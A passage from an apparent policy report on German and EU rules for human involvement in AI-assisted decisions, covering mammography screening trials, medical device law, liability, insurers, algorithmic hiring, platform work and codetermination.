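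The Ethics Council's nine recommendations for medicine contain a similar tension. The council held that completely replacing doctors would endanger patients' well-being and that even severe staff shortages don't justify it. But it also held that if careful studies show an AI application to be superior to conventional treatment, all relevant patients must have access to it. These positions are compatible as long as doctors with AI do better than AI alone. Where they do worse, as in some of the experiments on human review, the council needs a reason other than accuracy for not replacing doctors. For complex treatment, its reason is that patients need a person to talk to. This is convincing for a patient choosing between surgery and chemotherapy, but less so when a radiologist reads an X-ray without meeting the patient.

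The council also wanted manufacturers to present results in a way that counteracts automation bias, and hospitals to train staff so that they do not lose their skills.

### Software as a medical device

Software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It needs a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements. Its risk class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets before it receives the mark. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, has to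 assess the device.

Guidance from the national authorities distinguishes between software that informs a doctor and software that settles the diagnosis, which the text of Rule 11 does not. For a patient in a critical condition, the guidance puts software that only informs treatment in class IIa, software that steers treatment in class IIb, and software that itself diagnoses or treats in class III. The manufacturer chooses the intended purpose, so it has a reason to understate the software's role.

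None of this requires a person to make the decision. The MDR expressly covers devices whose built-in diagnosis largely determines the treatment, such as automated defibrillators, and puts them in class III. A fully automatic defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers the shock itself. Waiting for a doctor would defeat its purpose, as waiting for the driver would with emergency braking. Device law regulates whether a product is safe and works as intended, and leaves who may practise medicine to national law.

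Under the AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device, which covers most diagnostic AI. Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that the compromise on the Digital Omnibus kept such devices in the high-risk category but let the European Commission limit duplicate requirements. The high-risk duties for these devices start in August 2028.

The AI Act may never apply in full to AI in medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for these products, so that the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The European Parliament's public health committee approved a version that largely keeps the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Trevino points out in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the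 same reform would relax the classification of certain devices. A product moved from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body and would also stop being high-risk under the Act.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't extend to diagnostic devices, so a patient can't use it to find out what part an AI system played in reading her mammogram.

### Two doctors for every mammogram

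Germany invites women to breast cancer screening every two years. Two physicians must read each set of images independently, in different places or at different times, and without knowing each other's findings. If they disagree, they settle the case in a consensus conference with the physician in charge of the programme, who takes responsibility for the result. These rules are in section 16 of the cancer screening directive of the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA, 2026), which determines what public health insurance covers.

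*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from 2011 to 2016 in which German screening detected only 70 to 72 percent of cancers, even with two readers. Radiologists are also scarce, and the work is repetitive because more than 99 in 100 women screened have no cancer.

In PRAIM, the largest German study of AI in screening, two radiologists still read each examination. The study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed about 460,000 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. A woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer.

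The system, Vara MG, influenced radiologists at two different moments:

- Before they opened an examination, they could see in their worklist whether the AI had tagged it as "normal". It did so for 57 percent of all examinations.
- If a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI considered it highly suspicious, an alert called the *safety net* appeared and marked the spot. She then had to confirm or change her judgment.

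The tag can bias the radiologist's reading because it appears beforehand, whereas the alert appears only afterwards. Eisemann and colleagues write that the tag may exploit automation bias, since radiologists are less likely to recall a healthy woman for further tests if the AI has tagged her images as normal. The median reading took 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. With four images per woman, the median for tagged examinations works out to 4 seconds an image. That is very quick for what the 2026 motion calls a critical examination, although trained readers are fast anyway.

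After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, while recall rates were similar. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

These results should be read with some caution. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, which made the two groups hard to compare. The researchers had to adjust their analysis for this. The team also included staff of Vara, the company that makes the system. More than half of the additional cancers were *in situ*, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so treating them doesn't help her.

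### Letting AI choose the number of readers

The Swedish MASAI trial gave AI more influence and tested it more rigorously. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

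Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent in the control group. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The detection rate was higher with AI for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, which makes overdiagnosis less of a concern than in PRAIM.

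Interim results had already shown that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* explains that this was because about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader. If 90 women in 100 need one reading and 10 need two, radiologists do 110 readings, which is 45 percent fewer than the 200 they would do if each examination were read twice.

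The remaining step would be to have no human read the examinations that the AI considers normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that in PRAIM, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, with 15 percent fewer recalls. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the roughly 155,000 examinations tagged normal, and without a human reader those women would have received an all-clear. To find these cancers, the radiologists recalled 1,905 women. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, reading every tagged examination twice would take about 3,400 hours, or nearly 170 hours for each cancer found. Whether that is justified depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time.

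| Set-up | Who reads an image the AI finds unsuspicious? | Allowed in German screening? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard double reading | Two doctors, without AI | Yes |
| PRAIM | Two doctors, at least one with the AI viewer | Yes |
| AI as second reader | One doctor and the AI | No |
| MASAI | One doctor, supported by the AI | No |
| PRAIM's hypothetical scenario | Nobody | No |

In MASAI, a doctor still made the final decision in every case, at least in the usual sense. Suppose a woman has a faint tumour and a score of 9. One radiologist reads her images, sees nothing and gives her the all-clear. If her score had been 10, a second radiologist would also have read them and might have spotted the tumour. The first radiologist judged the images normal, but the woman's score and the cut-off determined that nobody else would read them. The people who set the cut-off controlled that decision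 without knowing anything about her.

The German rule protects the two readers from each other's influence but doesn't mention the influence of software. In PRAIM, both readers used the AI viewer for about 108,000 women. If both saw the same "normal" tag before they looked at the images, their mistakes are probably less independent than the rule is meant to ensure, even though neither knew the other's finding.

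If nobody read the images, the all-clear would arguably fall under Article 22 GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, because a woman who gets it by mistake loses months of treatment. The article's stricter conditions for health data would then also apply. A MASAI-style system is harder to classify, since a doctor gives the result and the AI determines only how carefully the programme checks it.

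### Whether Germany will drop a reader

The G-BA shows no sign of dropping one of the two doctors who read each mammogram. Its *Beschlussentwurf des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie (KFE-RL)* (2026), a draft prepared for its meeting on 15 October, would lower the minimum age for screening from 50 to 45. It keeps double reading and doesn't mention AI, so the same doctors would have more images to read.

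Schleswig-Holstein has gone further than the national programme. Its separate QuaMaDi programme, for women with a higher risk or suspected breast cancer and for aftercare, has allowed AI to do the second reading since July 2025. Previously, a second, independent radiologist assessed every mammogram there, according to the health insurer AOK (2025). A British trial of the same idea started in November 2026, with 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). In an earlier Swedish study summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

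Reimbursement is another obstacle. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Röko 2026* (2026), Mathias Goyen of GE HealthCare complained in May 2026 that AI mammography still had no clear route to reimbursement in routine German care, and that a lack of evidence was no longer the reason. His company sells mammography equipment, but he has a point about the evidence for adding AI to human reading. Using AI to replace a human reader raises problems that a trial of detection rates doesn't settle.

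Using AI in breast screening could reduce the number of doctors who get enough practice. German screening readers normally have to read the images of at least 5,000 women a year. A unit that screens 20,000 women produces 40,000 readings under the present rule, enough for eight readers. With MASAI's approach it would produce about 22,000, enough for four. The unit would save money and ease its staff shortage, but half as many doctors would keep the skill needed to notice the AI's mistakes. The Polish endoscopy study gives some support for this concern, though the later Norwegian trial is more reassuring.

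### Liability in both directions

A doctor who harms a patient by falling below the professional standard owes damages, and in most cases the hospital does too. Under section 630a, the standard is what a careful doctor in the same specialty would have done at the time. A doctor can fall below it either by following an AI system's advice or by ignoring that advice.

If the AI tags an examination as normal and the radiologist passes it despite a clearly visible tumour, she can't use the tag as a defence, because she owed the patient her own reading. If the tumour was so faint that most careful radiologists would have missed it, she isn't liable, despite the AI's error. In Dratsch's experiment, however, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. This complicates the distinction, because if careful specialists are regularly misled, a court has to decide whether the standard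 is how they actually behave or how they ought to behave.

The woman could also seek compensation from the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. She would still have to show that the software was defective, and a system that misses a few cancers in 100,000 examinations isn't obviously defective. She might argue instead that the clinic is liable for the AI as it is for faulty equipment, because section 630h presumes an error when a risk materialises that the clinic could fully control. That argument seems doubtful for a system whose mistakes no clinic can predict.

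Suppose the radiologist finds nothing, the safety net marks a spot in the left breast, and she rejects the alert because she takes it for an old scar. Fourteen months later the woman has a tumour there. The radiologist isn't liable just because the AI was right. But the software has probably recorded the alert, its position and her rejection, and the medical expert in court knows about the tumour. If the expert considers the mistake gross, the court also presumes under section 630h that it caused the harm, and the radiologist has to prove that it didn't.

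If a radiologist accepts a false alert, the woman has another examination and perhaps a biopsy. That is unpleasant, but a court is unlikely to fault a doctor for following up a suspicious spot. A radiologist who thinks about her own legal risk therefore has reason to accept almost every alert. In PRAIM, however, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. If all of them had led to recalls, the AI group would have had up to 10 percent more recalls, most of them probably for healthy women. Nobody knows yet how many of the rejections were right, because the researchers need two to three years of follow-up.

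This pressure will grow as the standard of care rises. AI is not currently part of the German screening standard, so a clinic commits no error by not using it. Trials like MASAI could lead medical societies to recommend AI in their guidelines, and courts rely heavily on guidelines. A clinic might then have to justify not using AI, and a doctor who rejected an alert would have to explain why. The Ethics Council's demand that patients get access to superior AI also favours its use. The doctor could still overrule the system, but at her own risk, while agreeing with it would usually be safe. Liability law could therefore have the opposite effect to the reversed duty to give reasons that the council considered for officials.

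Guidelines could prevent some of this by naming situations in which the AI often raises false alarms, such as scars from earlier operations, and stating that a brief written reason is enough to reject an alert in those situations. Screening units could also have another doctor review every rejected alert. In PRAIM, that would have meant 1,156 extra reviews among 260,739 women, which is little extra work for making it less dangerous to disagree with the AI.

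### When the insurer decides

A health insurer's decision can affect treatment as much as a doctor's, but the person who makes it is usually not a clinician. Suppose a woman who has lost 60 kilos asks her public insurer to pay for surgery to remove excess skin. Software recommends a refusal because most such operations are cosmetic. The clerk who decides has no medical training and has never seen her. A doctor at the Medical Service, which gives insurers expert opinions, can judge whether the skin causes infections but can't approve the operation. Her surgeon has examined her but can't decide whether the insurer pays. Authority, independent medical expertise and direct knowledge of the patient are therefore spread over three people, and a clerk who signs the refusal without asking the Medical Service adds very little to the software's recommendation.

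Medical licensing law doesn't help a patient whose insurer refuses to pay, because the refusal doesn't count as practising medicine. Public insurers fall under the rule on automating social benefits, and a request that depends on someone's state of health should be a reason for a person to handle the case. The patient can file an objection, which usually goes to a committee of representatives of insured people and employers, who are generally not clinicians.

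A request for an operation can be approved without anyone deciding on it. The insurer normally has three weeks to answer, or five if it asks for an expert opinion. If it misses the deadline without giving a sufficient reason, the request counts as approved, and the patient can pay for the operation and claim the cost back. Lawmakers evidently thought a late human decision could be worse for patients than none.

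Private insurers may grant claims automatically. They may also reduce claims automatically when they apply binding fee rules for medical treatment, for instance if a doctor has charged more than the fee schedule permits, but the customer can then demand that a person review the result. Automation is sensible here because checking an invoice against a schedule takes no medical judgment. The exception for fee rules doesn't cover decisions about whether the treatment was necessary, which do require medical judgment.

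Annex III of the AI Act lists software that assesses whether people are entitled to public health services. From December 2027, patients will therefore have a right to an explanation when an insurer uses such software to refuse an operation, but not when a mammogram is misread.

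## Hiring, management and dismissal

German law reserves diagnosis to doctors, but it requires no licence to hire or dismiss people. Employers may use software for much of the selection, within limits set by the GDPR, the rights of works councils and an old rule that a dismissal must be signed on paper. The EU has gone further only for people who work through platforms, by requiring that a human make any decision to close their accounts. Germany has not yet turned that requirement into law.

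### A thousand applicants for five jobs

A logistics company advertises five jobs for warehouse supervisors and receives 1,000 applications. Software ranks them and forwards the top 50 to a recruiter, who reads all 50 and hires five people. She can truthfully say that she chose the new supervisors, but she rejected only 45 applicants. The software's ranking eliminated the other 950, whose names she never saw.

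The 950 rejections appear to meet all the conditions of Article 22 GDPR. Only software evaluated the applicants, and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. A GDPR recital gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The company therefore needs an exception. Consent is a weak basis, because applicants who fear for their chances can hardly refuse it freely. The company would probably argue that automation was necessary for entering into a contract, but the data protection authorities accept this argument for tens of thousands of applications, far more than the 1,000 here. At five minutes each, a recruiter could read them all in about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

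If the exception does apply, the company must still offer human intervention. Timing matters more here than it does for a loan, because a bank can still lend the money after reopening a rejected file, but even a sympathetic review can't help an applicant ranked 212th once five other people have signed their contracts. For the right to be useful, the company would have to send the 950 rejections and deal with complaints before it fills the jobs.

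The recruiter's own choices fall outside Article 22 if she really considers the files. She might still rely heavily on the ranks, and the company could reduce that risk by hiding the ranks of the 50 applicants whose files she receives. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment often disregarded the AI's recommendation, but they could see both applicants, whereas a recruiter can't overrule the software in favour of someone it never showed her.

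| Stage | Who loses out | What settles it | Article 22 GDPR | AI Act from December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software targets the advert | People who never see it | The targeting | Unclear, probably not in most cases | High-risk |
| Software ranks and cuts | 950 applicants | The ranking and the cut-off | Applies | High-risk |
| Recruiter chooses from 50 | 45 applicants | The recruiter, if she reads the files | Does not apply | High-risk, because the ranking still informs her choice |

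The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems for recruitment, promotion and termination, for monitoring and evaluating staff, and for allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits. The supplier of the ranking can't use the exemption for systems with little influence on decisions, because the ranking profiles applicants. From December 2027, the company will have to tell applicants that it uses such a system, and all 995 rejected applicants could ask for an explanation under Article 86. But the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to read the 950 files. Since February 2025, employers have been banned from using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the company may not score how nervous applicants look in a video interview.

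The company could estimate how many suitable applicants the ranking missed by having the recruiter read 50 files drawn at random from the 950. If the recruiter would have shortlisted two of them, the ranking has probably missed about 38 suitable people, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate. The check takes about four hours and gives those 50 applicants a human decision, but the other 900 still have none.

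### The strictest rule in EU law

Under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's contract or account, or take any other equally detrimental decision. Few EU rules come so close to the popular formula that humans should make the final decision. Article 10 also protects the self-employed, as do the directive's other rules on algorithmic management. AK Wien's *Rechtliche Änderungen im Zusammenhang mit Plattformarbeit* explains that lawmakers based the directive on the EU's powers over data protection as well as working conditions. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

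In practice, the directive differs from the GDPR in when a person reviews the case. Suppose a courier earns 90 euros a day, and one Friday night the app registers her phone in two places within a minute and flags her account as possibly lent to someone else. If a GDPR exception applies, the platform may block her automatically and have an employee review the case when she complains. If that takes ten working days, she has lost 900 euros by the time the employee discovers a GPS error. Under the directive, someone has to review the case before the platform blocks her. Platforms will object, with some justification, that someone using a stolen account can do damage within minutes, but the rule also covers suspensions, so a platform that wants to block accounts at night needs someone on duty then.

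Software may make other significant decisions, but the worker has a right to an explanation and can ask for a review. The platform must give her a contact person to discuss the decision with, and it must reply in writing to a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, compensate her.

The line between these two kinds of decision will cause disputes. A platform could leave the courier's account open and stop offering her orders. Each order that goes to someone else is a routine allocation, but after a week the result is the same as a suspension. The wording on equally detrimental decisions should cover this, though she would first have to notice that her lack of work was not just due to low demand.

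The directive also protects the people who oversee automated systems. They must have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing so. The AI Act also requires that overseers have authority, but it does not protect them from reprisals. Such protection would have been useful in the Polish job centres. Under the directive, platforms must also involve workers' representatives in evaluating the effects of their automated systems at least every two years.

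The directive doesn't define when a human being has "taken" a decision, so on a literal reading a platform could comply by having an employee approve each account closure without reviewing it.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with much the same problem under Article 22 GDPR when it ruled on 4 April 2023 in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

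Uber had deactivated several drivers after its software pointed to fraud. The company said that people had made these decisions. Its specialist risk team in Kraków investigated suspicious accounts, and Uber deactivated a driver only if two members of the team agreed. A lower court had found this convincing in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the team members had, or that anyone had talked to the drivers before deciding. The appeal court concluded that human involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

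On paper, Uber's procedure was stricter than most because it involved two people, but both may have seen little more than the same fraud alert. The court also expected Uber to supply the evidence, which seems right, since a driver in London can't find out what somebody in Kraków read. Case notes on what the team had checked would have helped Uber, as would records of drivers it had cleared despite a fraud alert.

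The ruling on Ola was mainly about scores and the distribution of rides. Ola's software calculated how likely a driver was to commit fraud and built a profile of each driver's earnings. The court found that this too involved automated decision-making, so Ola had to explain how the decision-making worked. A human decision about deactivation would have come late for Ola's drivers, because the scores could already affect which rides they got.

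Uber did not immediately give the drivers their explanations after they won. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court held that Uber owed 584,000 euros in penalties for failing to comply in the case of two drivers.

German courts don't have to follow Dutch ones, but they apply the same GDPR. Once Germany has a law on platform work, its courts will probably also want to know what information the person who closed an account had when she did it.

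### Germany misses the deadline

Germany did not turn the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Six days earlier, rbb's *Deutschland verfehlt EU-Frist für besseren Schutz von Lieferfahrern* reported that the labour ministry did not have a draft bill. The ministry said internal coordination was under way and a draft would follow soon, but did not answer questions about the timetable. According to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), Germany was the only member state to abstain when the Council adopted the directive in October 2024, because the coalition at the time could not agree.

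Most other countries are late as well. By 1 December only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws, Simet and Bacciarelli write. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged member states to put the directive into law "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take Germany to the Court of Justice, but that won't help a blocked courier soon. Until Germany passes a law, she usually has to rely on the GDPR.

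The German debate has focused on subcontractors. In September 2026 the Bundesrat asked the government for a bill and called for a rule requiring food and grocery delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. According to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), the government is examining such a rule but doesn't currently plan to extend the directive's protections beyond platform work. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, think a ban on subcontracted couriers would be very helpful.

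Direct employment would also make it easier to find the person who decided to block a courier, because the same company would control both her account and her contract. At present, a platform can block a courier who is employed by a small subcontractor. The platform says it has not dismissed anyone, since she was never its employee. The subcontractor says it has no work for her without an account and no influence over the app. She may have lost her job without either company admitting to a decision.

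Holger Schäfer of the German Economic Institute, which is close to employers, warned in May against new rules based on weak evidence. His concern in *Plattformarbeit* (Schäfer, 2026) about new obstacles for the self-employed is an argument about who should count as an employee. It is weaker against the rule on account closures, because a courier who loses her account through a GPS error loses her income whether she is employed or self-employed.

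### A signature on paper

Employees in Germany have an older protection against dismissal by app. Under section 623 of the Civil Code, a dismissal is valid only in writing, and electronic form doesn't count. Someone with the authority to dismiss has to sign a letter by hand, and the original has to reach the employee. If a delivery company blocks an employed courier in its app but sends no letter, she is still employed, and the company will usually still owe her wages as long as she is ready to work.

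Section 623 secures only the formal authority to sign. A manager can comply with it by spending ten minutes signing 40 letters to people whom software has picked. Dismissal law constrains employers more by requiring reasons. CMS's *Labour and employment law 2026* (2026) explains that after six months in an organisation with more than ten employees, a dismissal needs sufficient grounds, or a labour court will declare it invalid. A low score from a performance system is not enough by itself, because the employer has to prove the facts behind it. If there is a works council, the employer must also tell it the reasons before every dismissal and let it respond, or the dismissal is void.

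If a company has to cut 20 of 100 similar jobs, it must take account of each person's length of service, age, maintenance obligations and severe disability when choosing whom to dismiss. Many employers already use a points table for this, and software can add up the points at least as well as a manager. If the employer and the works council have agreed on the table in a formal works agreement, the courts check the weighting only for gross errors. In that case, people make most of the decision when they negotiate the weighting, such as how many points an employee gets for each child. Somebody should still check for employees whose circumstances the table misses.

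None of these rules protects someone whose fixed-term contract runs out, because no one has to dismiss her. The governing coalition wants to make such contracts more common. Under the Bundesregierung's *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (2026), employers could keep people hired by the end of 2030 on fixed-term contracts without giving a reason for up to four years, with up to six extensions, instead of the present two years and three extensions. At each extension, software could recommend whom to keep, and the others would leave without a signed letter or a hearing of the works council. Article 22 GDPR would arguably apply if no person looked at the recommendations, but that would probably be hard to prove if a manager had glanced at them.

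### What a works council can demand

AI projects can trigger a works council's rights to information, to consultation and to full codetermination, according to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026). Codetermination is the strongest of these, because the employer may not go ahead without the council's agreement. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The relevant sections of the Works Constitution Act would affect the logistics company's ranking system like this:

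| Section | The works council's right | For the ranking system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | Information, and advice from knowledgeable employees or an outside expert | A statistician can test whether older applicants rank lower, at the company's expense |
| 87(1) no. 6 | Codetermination over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance | The system may not log how the recruiter works without the council's agreement |
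| 90 | Early information and consultation on planned work processes, including the use of AI | The company has to present its plans while they can still change |
| 95 | Consent to guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals, even if AI draws them up | The council may have a say in the criteria and the cut-off |

Since 2021, the law has presumed that a works council needs an expert when it has to assess AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on who the expert is and what the advice costs.

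Section 95 is the most promising provision for the 950 applicants. A company could argue that its ranking is only a suggestion, not a guideline. That is plausible for the 50 files on the recruiter's desk but much less so for the 950 applicants, because for them the criteria are final. The council could, for example, refuse to accept a cut-off unless somebody also reads a random sample.

In companies with more than 20 employees, the works council also has to consent to each hire, and it can ask to see the documents of all applicants, including those the recruiter never saw. This lets it look for people the software wrongly excluded. But it has only a week to respond, and it can refuse only on a legal ground, such as a breach of an agreed selection guideline, not merely because it prefers a different candidate.

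Section 87 has the widest reach. It mentions devices intended to monitor employees, but the Federal Labour Court applies it to devices that are objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), an employers' association paper, concludes that introducing AI regularly requires the works council's agreement. In one exception, the Hamburg labour court saw no codetermination right where employees used ChatGPT in a browser through private accounts and the employer could not see what they typed.

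This right can hinder checks on human review. To find out whether the recruiter corrects the ranking, the company needs to record how often she departs from it, or plant test applications and see how she handles them. Both methods monitor her performance, so the works council can object, and it has good reason to, because a record of overrides can be used to single out employees who often disagree with the system. A sensible compromise would be to evaluate the figures only for a whole team and bar their use in appraisals, but in a company with a single recruiter, the team's figures would still be hers alone.

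Works agreements can also require that people make the final decision, which the statutes do not. Gerst's *Mitbestimmte KI*, a presentation for the metalworkers' union IG Metall, describes a group-wide agreement at IBM in Germany that lists a final decision by people among its subjects. The agreement builds on the requirements of the European Commission's expert group and also provides for arbitration bodies, an AI ethics council and a scheme to grade risks. Other workforces can negotiate a similar agreement if they have a works council, but fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has one. Those that do tend to be large.

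### The dispute over codetermination

Employers want to weaken these rights or at least speed up the process. Rhein-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reports that they find much of codetermination too slow and some of it too far-reaching. CMS, a law firm that takes the companies' perspective, complains that even software updates are regularly subject to significant delays and that some companies abandon digital projects.

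IG Metall rejected the employers' proposals, as dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reports. The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) wants new, clear rules on codetermination and thinks companies often introduce AI in a problematic way, according to its *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026). The two sides sometimes cooperate. In November the service union ver.di and a research institute published ten joint principles for combining AI's possibilities with employees' interests, in Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026).

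In July 2026 the governing coalition announced that companies should be able to introduce software and updates faster, in line with codetermination rights, and asked unions and employers for proposals by mid-October. According to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026), the union confederation DGB and the employers' confederation BDA have agreed on a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI, but not on the role of codetermination. CMS had warned that leaving the matter to unions and employers could delay binding rules for years.

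The employers' complaint about updates is partly fair, because a works council gains little from negotiating over a security patch for a calendar. But an update to the ranking software could change which 950 people it rejects, and the supplier may describe that update just as briefly as the patch. A reform could let routine updates through quickly and keep full codetermination for systems that score, rank or monitor people. The coalition's programme doesn't make that distinction.

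Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, argues from the union side that standards that apply beyond a single company are indispensable in the medium term, however hard works councils try. At the logistics company, for example, the works council may be negotiating with managers who don't know how the ranking works either, while the supplier sells the same product to hundreds of employers.

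### The missing employee data act

An employee data act could have set such standards. The GDPR lets member states pass more specific rules on employees' data, and the AI Act allows laws that protect workers better than it does. In October 2024 the German labour and interior ministries presented a draft that would have regulated the profiling of applicants and employees and given them more information about the use of AI. The governing coalition collapsed a month later, before the cabinet had approved the draft.

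The present coalition has not revived the employee data act drafted in 2024. In its July programme, it promises simpler data protection and a single code of data law, but doesn't mention such an act. The code could include a chapter on employment, but the programme's emphasis on using all the room for manoeuvre in the GDPR to promote growth doesn't suggest that the chapter would be stricter than the 2024 draft.

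For now, employers and employees depend on general rules and a short section of the Federal Data Protection Act. That section is in doubt because in 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU objected to a nearly identical provision in Hesse. The federal section also has no rule on when a person must decide.

### Plans for an EU law

The European Parliament wants to extend to all workers much of the protection that platform workers are supposed to get. On 17 December 2025 it voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a directive on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. Under the Parliament's proposals, people would have to make decisions about hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and disciplinary measures. Unlike section 623, the proposals would cover employees whose fixed-term contracts expire on a software recommendation.

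The Parliament can't introduce a bill itself. Two weeks before the vote, the Commission had started consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, which it planned to propose by the end of 2026. Algorithmic management was among the topics. In February, Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry's association, still treated EU rules on algorithmic management as a future prospect. European trade unions favour a directive, while the employers' federation BusinessEurope considers the existing laws sufficient.

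Requiring a human to make the final decision would be much harder to carry out for hiring than for dismissal. The logistics company might dismiss three people a year, so a manager can spend a full day on each case, but it rejects 995 of the 1,000 applicants for a single advert. If each rejection counted as a hiring decision, somebody would have to read all 1,000 files. If only the five contracts counted, the company could carry on as before.
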